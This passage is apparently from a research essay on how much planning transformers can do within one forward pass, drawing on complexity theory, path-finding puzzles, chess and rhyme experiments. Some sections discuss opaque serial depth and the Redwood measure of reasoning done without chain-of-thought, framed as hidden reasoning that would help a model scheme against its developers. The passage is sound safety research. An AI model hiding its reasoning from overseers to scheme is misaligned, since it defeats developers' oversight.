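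These tables only record whether a path exists. To choose a move, a planner can store the length of the shortest known path between each pair and, in every round, take the minimum over all midpoints. It then moves to the neighbour that gives the shortest total journey. A network that did this in its activations would compare possible futures before choosing, so it would count as planning internally, even though it never runs through a route from start to finish.

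In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that does path doubling. It uses 17 layers to read the map, two for each round and one to read off the answer. For a map of $n$ places this comes to

$$18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$$

layers. A network with 32 layers could handle 128 places, and one with 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion.

In practice, context length would limit such a network long before the number of layers did, because the construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens after the map to store the results for each triple of places. A map of 128 places needs about 2.1 million blank tokens, but the larger Gemma 3 models accept only 128,000 tokens in total. A map of 50 places would nearly fill that space.

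Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, avoid the blank tokens by letting the network's width grow slowly with the input and letting each position compute any function of its own numbers. The number of layers they need depends on the logarithm of the map's diameter, which is the greatest number of links needed to travel between any two connected places. A large map with short routes therefore takes few layers.

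They also study a simpler task in which every item points to one other item and the network must follow a chain of $k$ pointers. For this task, $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers are enough, or six for a chain of 16. At each step, every position copies the pointer held by the position it points to, which doubles the distance its own pointer covers. The path-finding puzzle used by Xu and colleagues has this structure when read backwards from the target, because every point on a branch has only one predecessor. Depth therefore cannot explain why models failed to learn it at six to eight steps.

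A constant number of layers is probably not enough to find arbitrarily long routes. Reachability on a map with one-way links is complete for NL, a class that contains TC0 and that theorists believe is larger. Sanford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different conjecture, about networks of computers that each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. They prove that such computers can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers. The conjecture is that the computers need about $\log N$ rounds to distinguish one ring of $N$ places from two separate rings of $N/2$. Each place has two neighbours in both cases, so no computer can distinguish them from its own part of the map alone.

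If that conjecture holds, a transformer can manage with less than logarithmic depth only if its width grows in proportion to the size of the map or the number of blank tokens grows faster than any polynomial, according to *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024).

### When actions have uncertain results

On the map, the planner knows where each link leads. In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty, an action can lead to several states, each with a known probability, and earns a known reward. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, and the planner looks for one with the highest expected total reward.

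Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding an optimal policy for a Markov decision process is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and a problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it. A fast parallel solution to any P-complete problem would therefore give one for everything in P, which very few theorists believe exists. The result holds whether the process runs for a limited number of steps, runs forever with later rewards counting less, or runs forever with the goal of maximizing average reward. They also proved that all three versions can be solved very fast in parallel when each action has only one possible result.

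The standard way to compute an optimal policy works backwards from the end. Let $V_t(s)$ be the best expected total from state $s$ with $t$ steps left. Then

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \right],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$. The values for all states can be updated at once, but each round needs the values from the round before, so looking 16 steps ahead takes 16 rounds.

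Doubling doesn't work here, at least not in the same way. On a map, the best route from a start to a midpoint is the same whatever happens afterwards, so one number per pair of places is enough to summarize the first half of the journey. Under uncertainty, the planner cannot choose the midpoint. Whether a gamble in the first half is worthwhile depends on the values of all the places it might end, and those values come from the second half. A summary of the first half would have to give the best policy for every possible set of later values. With ten states and two actions in each, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies for a single step and $2^{80}$ for eight steps.

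This only shows that one shortcut fails, but a small construction makes it plausible that no other shortcut works. Any circuit of AND and OR gates with 0s and 1s at its inputs can be turned into a game. A piece starts at the output gate and moves back towards the inputs. At an OR gate the planner chooses which wire it follows, and at an AND gate a coin toss decides. The planner is penalized if the piece ends on a 0. A gate or input is safe if the planner can be sure of avoiding the penalty from there. An OR gate is therefore safe if at least one of the gates or inputs feeding it is safe, while an AND gate is safe only if both are. This means the planner can be sure of avoiding the penalty exactly when the circuit outputs 1.

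Anyone who can find the best policy for this game can also evaluate the circuit, and evaluating circuits is P-complete. (If the circuit has NOT gates, one can push them back to the inputs before the game begins.) The number of moves in the game equals the depth of the circuit. If the planner could also choose the wire at AND gates, it would only need to determine whether some path leads to a 1, which is route-finding again.

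Extra layers help much less with this than with maps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) note that even a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length cannot solve P-complete problems unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) lists planning, along with state tracking and multi-step inference, among problems that are impractical to parallelise. That is too broad, since planning on a map whose links are certain parallelises well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the 1987 theorem to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. Their conclusion is safest for long plans in uncertain worlds.

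Suppose, for illustration, that one round of either method took two layers and that a network had 60 layers available. The network could do 30 rounds, which is enough to find a route of about a billion links on a map but only enough to look 30 steps ahead under uncertainty.

Thirty steps may still be enough for a nearly optimal answer. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as one a step earlier, everything after the fiftieth step adds at most $0.9^{50}$, or about half a percent, of the largest possible total. Fifty rounds would therefore come close to the optimum however long the process runs. The 1987 theorem is about exactly optimal policies, and a planner that accepts this small loss may need much less depth.

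### Large worlds with short descriptions

So far the planner has had a complete list of states, but real planning problems usually come as a short description from which the states follow. Twenty switches that can each be on or off take a few lines to describe but have $2^{20}$ states, or about a million. Path doubling would have to consider about $10^{18}$ triples of these states. It would still need at most 20 rounds, but no network could do that much work in each round.

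How a problem is written down can therefore matter as much as the problem itself. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) classifies planning problems by how the process is described and what kind of policy the planner may use. Some cases are highly parallelisable, while others need memory that grows exponentially with the length of the description.

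Even the number of steps can be written compactly, since a planning horizon of a billion steps takes only 30 binary digits. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the horizon is written in binary, computing an optimal policy is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, so no fixed-depth transformer can solve this planning problem, whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

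Serial depth is not the main obstacle in that case, though, because even a system with no limit on serial steps would need exponentially many of them. If a network fails to plan in a world with a vast number of states, the search may be too large for more serial depth to help. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* lists a version of this problem, under the name "AI planning", among the tasks that log-precision transformers cannot solve perfectly. The entry is correct on standard assumptions, but it is weak evidence that depth in particular stops a network from planning.

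### Theorems about long inputs and networks of real size

The TC0 bound describes transformers as inputs grow without limit, and implies little about inputs of any particular length. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that transformers may solve the same problems easily when $n$ is small. The formulas in their later paper imply that a transformer with 100 layers is deep enough to follow eight million permutations of five cards, or to find routes on a map of two trillion places. Most language models cannot read that many permutations, and none could read a map that large. If the limit applies only to problems larger than any realistic one, it would not explain why a trained network cannot plan.

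For most of these problems, the impossibility is also conditional on unproven conjectures. As Merrill and colleagues point out, nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. The conjectures have survived decades of attempts to refute them, so they are probably true, but the result for five cards would be false if TC0 turned out to equal NC1. Allen and colleagues' butterfly experiment does not depend on such a conjecture, but it covers only one laboratory stock, so its result is much narrower than a theorem.

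The theorems also concern the worst case, so impossibility results about exact answers do not by themselves limit average accuracy. A transformer that cannot solve a problem in this sense gets some inputs wrong, but those inputs might be rare. A network that finds the right route on 99 percent of maps has not solved reachability, though it would be a good planner by any ordinary standard. Merrill and Sabharwal note that some impossibility results extend to approximate answers, but this needs a separate proof for each problem.

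The positive results do not rule out a discovery limit. For example, the construction for route-finding has one set of positions for pairs of places and another for triples, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find such an arrangement.

### Counting operations in a finite network

Constant depth describes a model's behavior on inputs of every length, so it cannot be used to rank two real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a measure for comparing them, called opaque serial depth. They define a network's serial depth as the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. Opaque serial depth is the longest such computation that a system can run without passing through an interpretable step. For an ordinary language model, they treat each written token as interpretable, so the model's opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass.

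Unlike TC0 gates, which work on single bits, theirs work on whole numbers or fractions and take at most two inputs each. Adding up $T$ numbers therefore takes $\log_2 T$ sequential steps, whereas a TC0 circuit can do it in constant depth because its majority gates take any number of inputs.

They illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. In the first layer, every unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 operations in a row. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel (1 operation), adds the four products in pairs (2) and replaces a negative result with zero (1), for a total of 4. The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, for a total of 3. The serial depth is at most $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$.

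The same method gives upper bounds for the Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths. The last column shows each bound divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Operations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and nearly all of the added depth comes from extra layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran an automatic depth calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. The calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for this model, which has 91 billion weights, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Much of the difference arises because the mixture-of-experts model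 has 28 layers and the Gemma model has 48.

The figure of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B counts operations, not planning steps. Most of the model's layers take 169 operations: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward network, 2 for adding results together, and 68 that only rescale the numbers to keep them in a convenient range. A planner would have to fit its search around these operations.

Path doubling shows how much the two counts can differ. On a map of 128 places, each round takes eight operations in sequence, one to check both halves of each path and seven to combine the 128 midpoints in pairs. A circuit built for the purpose could therefore fit 561 rounds into 4,490 operations. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer uses 18 layers to read the map and give the answer, plus two for each round. With the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B, it could complete only four rounds, which is enough for a route of up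 to 16 links.

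## How far ahead do trained networks plan within one forward pass?

A network can have enough layers to plan many steps ahead and still never learn to do it. Xu and colleagues measured how many steps ahead language models learn to plan when training rewards only the final answer. The best models they trained learned to plan five steps ahead, and a newer model they could only prompt managed seven. Researchers have also found, in a chess network and in language models that write rhymes, some planning that nobody set out to train.

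### A puzzle without shortcuts

In a small version of the puzzle that Xu and colleagues used, the model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points:

9–4, 7–5, 1–8, 3–6, 7–2, 2–9, 6–0, 7–3, 5–1

The model is also given the centre, 7, and the target, 8, and must name the first point on the path from the centre to the target. The links form three branches, 7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–0, so the answer is 5. A model could find this by working back from 8 to its neighbour 1, then to 1's other neighbour, 5, and checking that 5 is next to the centre. Xu and colleagues count this as a three-step puzzle because each branch has three points beyond the centre.

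The candidate answers (2, 3 and 5) are all next to the centre and each appear in two links, and the branches are equally long, so none of these features reveals the answer. Xu and colleagues also assigned the numbers at random and kept every test puzzle out of the training set, so memorized answers would not help. They left out two-step puzzles, where the answer is simply the point next to the target.

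A model that picks a neighbour of the centre at random is right a third of the time in this example. To correct for guessing, Xu and colleagues converted accuracy into a skill score. With $k$ branches,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. For example, 60 percent accuracy on puzzles with five branches is a skill of 0.5.

The puzzles had two, three, four, five or ten branches. A model passed at a given number of steps if it beat guessing on at least one of these versions, by a margin that luck would produce less than once in 100,000 tests. This criterion doesn't require high accuracy. With two branches and 2,048 test puzzles, about 55 percent correct is enough.

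### Where training stopped

Xu and colleagues trained each model on puzzles of one length only, starting with three steps and adding a step until the model failed.

| Model | Training puzzles | Most steps learned | Numbers of branches solved at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (8 layers, 1.6 million weights) | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
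| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The Qwen models are made by Alibaba, and the number after the hyphen is the number of weights in billions. Making the model thousands of times larger let it plan only two steps further ahead. Larger models handled puzzles with many branches better, though, and the small transformer never learned puzzles with ten branches, even when they were only three steps long.

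The failures in the last column more likely occurred because a particular training run didn't happen to find the method than because the models had too few layers. Qwen 3-32B scored 0.99 on five-step puzzles with four or five branches but about zero on those with two or three. GPT-4o solved the ten-branch version but failed with four branches. The path back from the target is equally long in all these puzzles, so a network with enough layers for one should have enough for the others. Doubling or quadrupling the small transformer's layers, to 16 or 32, still left four-step puzzles unsolved.

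The larger models were also trained on far fewer puzzles. GPT-4o had 100, because training it through OpenAI's service costs money, while the small transformer had 100,000. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the limit for the commercial models, but they doubt that data alone would remove it. Scores usually fell from nearly perfect to chance with one extra step, whereas a model limited only by data might be expected to decline more gradually.

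OpenAI does not let outsiders train GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues switched off its hidden reasoning and asked it for the answer directly. It passed at five steps with instructions alone and at seven when the prompt also contained three solved examples. The five-step result is probably too low. On six-step puzzles with ten branches and no examples, the reported skill corresponds to 25 correct answers out of 100, one fewer than the criterion required. Guessing would average 10 and would produce 25 or more only about once in 76,000 tests. The model's scores on the other four six-step versions were also above zero. The criterion requires little skill, but it is hard to meet with only 100 test puzzles. The version they tested dates from March 2026, and more capable models have appeared since.

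Training went through two stages. A model first learned to name some neighbour of the centre, which is no more accurate than guessing among the branches. It then either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or began to memorize the training puzzles without improving on new ones. The jump was abrupt, as one would expect if a partly correct method brings no improvement.

The small transformer seems to have learned to work backwards from the target to the centre. On solved puzzles with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the links between the target and the centre, and deeper layers attended to links nearer the centre. On puzzles it failed to learn, it spread its attention about evenly over all the branches.

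Some mistakes by larger models also look like unfinished backward searches. When Xu and colleagues gave trained models longer puzzles than they had practised on, the models often named a later point on the correct branch instead of the first one. Such answers made up 95 percent of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. A model that traces one link at a time will eventually run out of layers, so models may be limited in how far they can carry out this method as well as in discovering it.

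### Why longer chains are harder to discover

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced this kind of puzzle and reported that models failed on it completely. They trained models to write out the whole path from the centre to the target. During training, a model saw the correct path so far each time it predicted the next point, so after the first point it could ignore the target and look up the next point on the branch. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues.

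To test for the cheat, researchers gave trained models a randomly chosen first point. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target. When they had to choose the first point themselves, they guessed, so with five branches they found the right path about a fifth of the time. The failure affected small transformers, a larger one pretrained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which has a different architecture.

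Once a model has learned the cheat, only its errors on the first point can teach it to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this leaves training with something close to a blind search. Suppose a network must find the right operation for each of $l$ steps and has $c$ candidates for each. There are

$$c^l$$

possible combinations, and if one wrong operation ruins the answer, a nearly correct combination scores no better than a random one. With ten candidates, three steps give 1,000 combinations and eight steps give 100 million. Their proof needs further assumptions about how learning works, and real networks need not search over a neat list of operations. Still, it explains how a task can be easy to carry out and very hard to learn.

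*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) similarly argues that once a model has perfected the cheat, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity, the problem of deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so a method that overlooks one bit does no better than guessing.

Xu and colleagues asked their models only for the first point. This makes the cheat impossible, but the models also never received the feedback from later points that the cheat wastes. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise finds that the first point is particularly hard to learn by itself.

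The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Bachmann and Nagarajan counted the centre as part of a branch, so their path of length five is a four-step puzzle in Xu and colleagues' terms. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) says that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported failures on graphs with as few as two such branches. In Xu and colleagues' study, the small transformer and Qwen 2.5-7B also failed at four steps. Xu and colleagues found successes because they also tested three-step puzzles and some much larger models.

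Two changes to the training helped in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. The first was to have the models give the path in reverse, from the target to the centre. Every point then has only one possible predecessor, and even small models trained from scratch learned the task. The second was to hide the correct path during training, so that the models had to work out every point from the list of links. This usually made the task too hard to learn, but the models succeeded on some of the easier graphs. They learned the points near the target first and worked back towards the centre, although the training did not specify this order.

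### Mixing easy and hard puzzles

Models plan much further ahead when they are trained on easy puzzles as well as hard ones. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on maps with up to 41 points. They built the maps so that puzzles needing each number of steps from 1 to 20 were equally common, and so that no simple rule of thumb would work. The model became nearly perfect at naming the next point on the way to the goal. A model trained only on puzzles of up to 12 steps could also solve puzzles of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

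A model trained on ordinary random maps did much worse. In such maps the goal is usually one or two steps away, and puzzles become exponentially rarer as they get longer. The model's accuracy was already low at five steps, although its training data included some puzzles of that length.

Saparov and colleagues also looked at how the successful network solved the task. Each position stored a set of points reachable from its own point, and each layer merged these sets to extend their range. This method is essentially path doubling, and the network learned it in training without being given it.

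The two sets of experiments differ in more than the mixture of puzzles. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million training examples, nearly 9,000 times as many as Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer. Their network could also read the whole list of links from any position, whereas a language model can only look back at earlier tokens, which makes it harder to combine links that appear in an inconvenient order. Easy puzzles probably help, because a network that can trace three links needs only one more repetition of the same operation to trace four. But we can't tell from this comparison alone how much of the improvement came from the mixture.

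Xu and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, since some of their comparisons keep the model the same. In one, already mentioned, training on five-step puzzles carried over to puzzles of up to eight steps. They also trained the small transformer to write out the path, then removed the written steps one at a time. On puzzles with two branches, it eventually solved six steps in a single forward pass, while the same network had failed at four when trained directly. With more branches, the gradual method did not get it past three steps, perhaps because such a small network has too little capacity.

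Theory points the same way. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs transformers with $k$ layers that can look

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps ahead, which for eight layers is 33. The construction uses a simplified form of attention that can read in both directions, so it does not apply directly to the small transformer. But it makes it even less likely that eight layers are too few for four steps.

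The failures at four to eight steps are therefore mostly discovery limits. The ceiling rises when engineers add easier puzzles or teach the method gradually, whereas an expressivity limit would not change with the training puzzles. This makes the ceiling less reassuring as a guide to whether a model will plan internally, because ordinary training data contain problems of many lengths, and the easy ones can help with the hard ones even if nobody arranges them as a curriculum. However, GPT-5.4 had learned from an enormous variety of text and still managed only seven steps on a very simple kind of map.

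Saparov and colleagues found that, even with mixed training, their models had more trouble learning as the number of points on the map grew, and that adding weights did not solve this.

### Looking ahead in chess

A network may also learn to look ahead when nobody designs its training to test planning. The best-studied example is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. The full engine uses a neural network to guide a separate program that searches possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that rates every legal move in a position in one forward pass. On its own, it plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

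They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent something about h4 before deciding on the knight move. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third.)

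The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. To find out which squares mattered, Jenner and colleagues changed each position slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on the changed position and copied the activations, one square and one layer at a time, into its run on the original. At the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the destination of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Replacing those on the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55. This comparison excluded the first move's destination and the square they had altered.

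Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, one of the 24 parallel attention operations in each layer, that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Blocking this connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads carry information between squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles with longer solutions. The network therefore seems to use the consequences of the third move when it chooses the first.

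Finally, they trained a small classifier to read the third move's destination from the activations, and it was right 92 percent of the time. The same kind of classifier was right only 15 percent of the time on a copy of the network with random weights. The trained network's activations therefore contain this information, and the experiments that changed activations show that the network uses it.

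Planning, in the sense of comparing possible futures, requires more than looking ahead along one good line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test for this comparison, but Cruz (2025) did in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network rated about equally. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compares the two lines.

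Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, though a classifier could detect the seventh only weakly. Seven moves seems to be near the network's limit. He concedes that his methods cannot determine whether the network plans or has learned sophisticated patterns. It may have learned something general, since the same attention head handles similar arrangements of squares whether they involve the first three moves or later ones.

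These seven moves are not directly comparable to the seven steps of GPT-5.4, because nobody has worked out the algorithm in the chess network and the number of serial operations it needs per move is unknown. A chess player can also skip most continuations by recognising bad ones, whereas Xu and colleagues' puzzle contains no hint about which branch is right.

The chess network had two advantages in training. It learned to predict how much search an earlier version of the full engine had devoted to each move, so its training targets already contained the results of looking ahead. Its training positions also came from whole games, so they presumably included short tactics as well as long ones. The network discovered how to look ahead by itself, but it had much more help than a model trained only on whether one final answer was right.

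Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the main experiments with similar results. They also passed each layer's activations directly to the part of the network that selects moves, to see what it would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer's activations produced the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. The evidence for look-ahead was about as strong in these puzzles as in the ones the network solved.

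The correct move in these puzzles was usually a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace it with a quiet move. In 97 percent of cases, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chose. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was the cause. When they changed the activations to weaken that preference, the network recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. A test that looks only at a network's choices can therefore miss planning that later layers overrode.

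### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models can also settle on a word well before they write it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". They found that the model had prepared two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before it reached the last word of the second line.

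Researchers may be able to read a word from a model's activations even if that word has no influence on what the model writes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* therefore counts a word as planned only if it affects the words that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses a related test to locate a plan. It replaces the activations at one position with those from a run aimed at a different rhyme, and counts the position as active in planning only if the swap redirects the output towards the new rhyme.

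Later studies of other models have found mixed evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights. It distinguishes forward planning, where a model represents a future word early, from backward planning, where that word shapes the text before it. For example, a model that has planned to end on "rabbit" might mention a garden first.

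*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested both in the Qwen 3 models by changing the activations at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for another. In the models with 8 and 14 billion weights, the second line then tended to end on the new rhyme.

The researchers then removed this influence, kept the words the model had written under it, and let the model choose the last word. If the model had been preparing for the new rhyme, those words should have led to it. But in nearly 60 percent of cases it went back to the original rhyme. The researchers conclude that Qwen 3 models plan forward but not backward. The models appear to represent a rhyme in advance but do little to make the words before it fit. This is less planning than Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, and it seems to conflict with the broader claims in *What's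 the plan?*, though the two studies used different measures.

In a typical couplet, the rhyme comes about eight words after the end of the first line. That is far ahead in the text, but planning the rhyme may take very few serial steps. The model has to retrieve a word that sounds right and fits the subject, and attention can then carry that word forward. In the path-finding puzzle, by contrast, the answer is the next token, but finding it takes a chain of lookups. The rhyme experiments are therefore good evidence that language models represent future words without being trained specifically to do so, but weak evidence about how long a chain of reasoning fits into one pass.

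### One step of learning per layer

A network can also do optimization other than planning within a forward pass. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that a transformer can use its layers to run gradient descent on examples in its prompt. If each attention layer does one step, the number of layers limits the number of steps.

Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and the model has to predict $y$ for a new number $x$. A simple method is to fit a line $y = wx$ by starting at $w = 0$ and repeatedly reducing the squared error. With step size $\eta$, the first step gives

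$$w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction is} \qquad w_1 x = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i x).$$

The second formula is also a simple kind of attention. It compares the new number with each earlier $x_i$ by multiplying them, and uses the products to weight the values $y_i$. If the layer also subtracts the current prediction from each $y_i$, the next layer can take a second step by repeating the operation on the remaining errors.

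For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit $w = 2$ exactly. With $\eta = 0.1$, one layer gives $w = 1$, two give 1.5 and three give 1.75. For $x = 3$ the predictions are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, while the right answer is 6. Each further layer halves the error.

The number of layers limits how many steps a network can take, but not how much each step achieves. With $\eta = 0.2$, the first layer reaches $w = 2$. A network with few layers might therefore compensate by learning a better step size or a faster method.

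This result shows that attention can implement gradient descent, but not whether large language models use it when they learn from examples in a prompt. Jenner and colleagues point out that such studies concern simple domains and networks trained for research, where one simple algorithm can solve the whole task. Many of the studies also compare outputs without examining the mechanism, and two different methods can give nearly the same predictions on easy problems. Ordinary attention rescales its weights to add up to one, which the formula above leaves out, and a language model's prompt is rarely a list of pairs from a single equation.

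Fitting a line also involves no choice between future actions. A network that fitted a line would resemble a mesa-optimizer, since it would improve an answer according to a measure of error, but it would not be planning.

### How long a problem can a model solve at once?

Another approach is to estimate how long a person would need for the hardest problems a model can answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* does this for easy mathematics problems, without chain-of-thought. It uses a method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is called the model's time horizon.

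If a model solves 80 percent of the problems that take a person one minute, 50 percent of those that take two minutes and 20 percent of those that take four, its time horizon is two minutes. Redwood Research uses the time horizon as a proxy for how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, because such hidden reasoning would make it easier for a model to scheme against its developers.

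The human times are uncertain. Redwood Research had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate, after reasoning, how long the median participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, would take on each problem. Redwood considers the estimates roughly reasonable but would prefer measured times. If every estimate were twice the true time, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the rate of growth from one model to the next would stay the same.

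Minutes of human work are also a poor measure of serial depth. A transformer can add fifty numbers in a few parallel rounds, though a person adds them one by one. A model may have memorized a formula that a student would have to derive. If the time horizon without chain-of-thought rises, models may have learned to carry out longer chains of steps, or they may have learned more facts and parallel shortcuts. The puzzles of Xu and colleagues are much more artificial, but each has a known number of links to trace.

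## Where does the comparison with developmental constraints hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for functions that a transformer could compute but training does not find. Researchers have measured similar biases in how genes map to shapes and how weights map to functions. The limit on serial depth is an odder case because it follows from mathematics but applies only to networks of a certain design. The comparison fails for animal planning, since a brain can keep working on a problem for as long as the animal has time.

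### Matching the terms

An organism's genotype is its set of genes, and many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. Biologists call the collection of all such genotypes a neutral set. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) applies the idea to neural networks, where the neutral space of a function is every setting of the weights that computes it. The weights correspond to the genotype, and the function corresponds to the phenotype.

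The architecture seems a natural counterpart to development, since it determines which function each setting of the weights produces. Similarly, Wagner (2011), in *Genotype networks shed light on evolutionary constraints*, treats protein folding as the counterpart of development for proteins, because folding turns a sequence of amino acids into a working shape.

| In organisms | In a transformer | Basis for the match |
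|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | Published |
| Phenotype | Function from inputs to outputs | Published |
| Development | Architecture | Inference |
| Mutation and selection | Gradient descent | Partly published |
| Variant that development cannot produce | Expressivity limit | Inference |
| Variant that rarely arises | Discovery limit | Inference |

Two of these matches are looser than they appear in the table. A phenotype includes an animal's internal anatomy, but a function specifies only which output goes with each input. A network that plans and a network that follows habits therefore compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. A proof that no network of a given design can compute a particular function also rules out planners of that design that would compute it. But a bias towards a particular function doesn't determine whether the networks that compute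 it will plan.

Development also builds a brain before the brain does most of its work, whereas the depth limit applies each time the network runs. In that respect, the depth limit is more like a limit on how long an animal can think before acting than a limit on which brains can grow. It still resembles a developmental constraint in that training cannot remove it.

### What kind of constraint is the depth limit?

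The TC0 limit on fixed-depth transformers resembles a universal constraint because it is mathematically proven and holds for every setting of the weights. But its scope is more like that of a local constraint, because engineers can build networks to which it doesn't apply.

One of Wagner's examples has both features. Diffusion is too slow to carry nutrients through a large body, so every organism above a certain small size needs a circulatory system. The physics is the same for all organisms, but an animal with a heart can grow large without breaking the laws of diffusion. Similarly, if the usual conjectures hold, long enough lists of card swaps take more serial steps than any fixed number of layers provides. A network that can add steps as the list grows can process these lists without violating that limit.

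Constraints also differ in whether they would recur if history were rerun. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* predicts that a rerun of evolution would produce the same spectrum of RNA shapes, while four-limbed animals might have a different number of digits. The TC0 bound would still apply to a fixed-depth transformer if it were retrained. The popularity of transformers is more like the number of digits, since it depends heavily on hardware that happens to be good at parallel work.

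### Shapes that mutation rarely produces

Richard Dawkins's biomorphs show how some variants can become more likely to arise than others. They are branching figures that a computer draws from nine whole numbers, which serve as genes. Eight set the directions and lengths of lines. The ninth sets the number of drawing stages, each of which adds branches to the ends of the existing ones.

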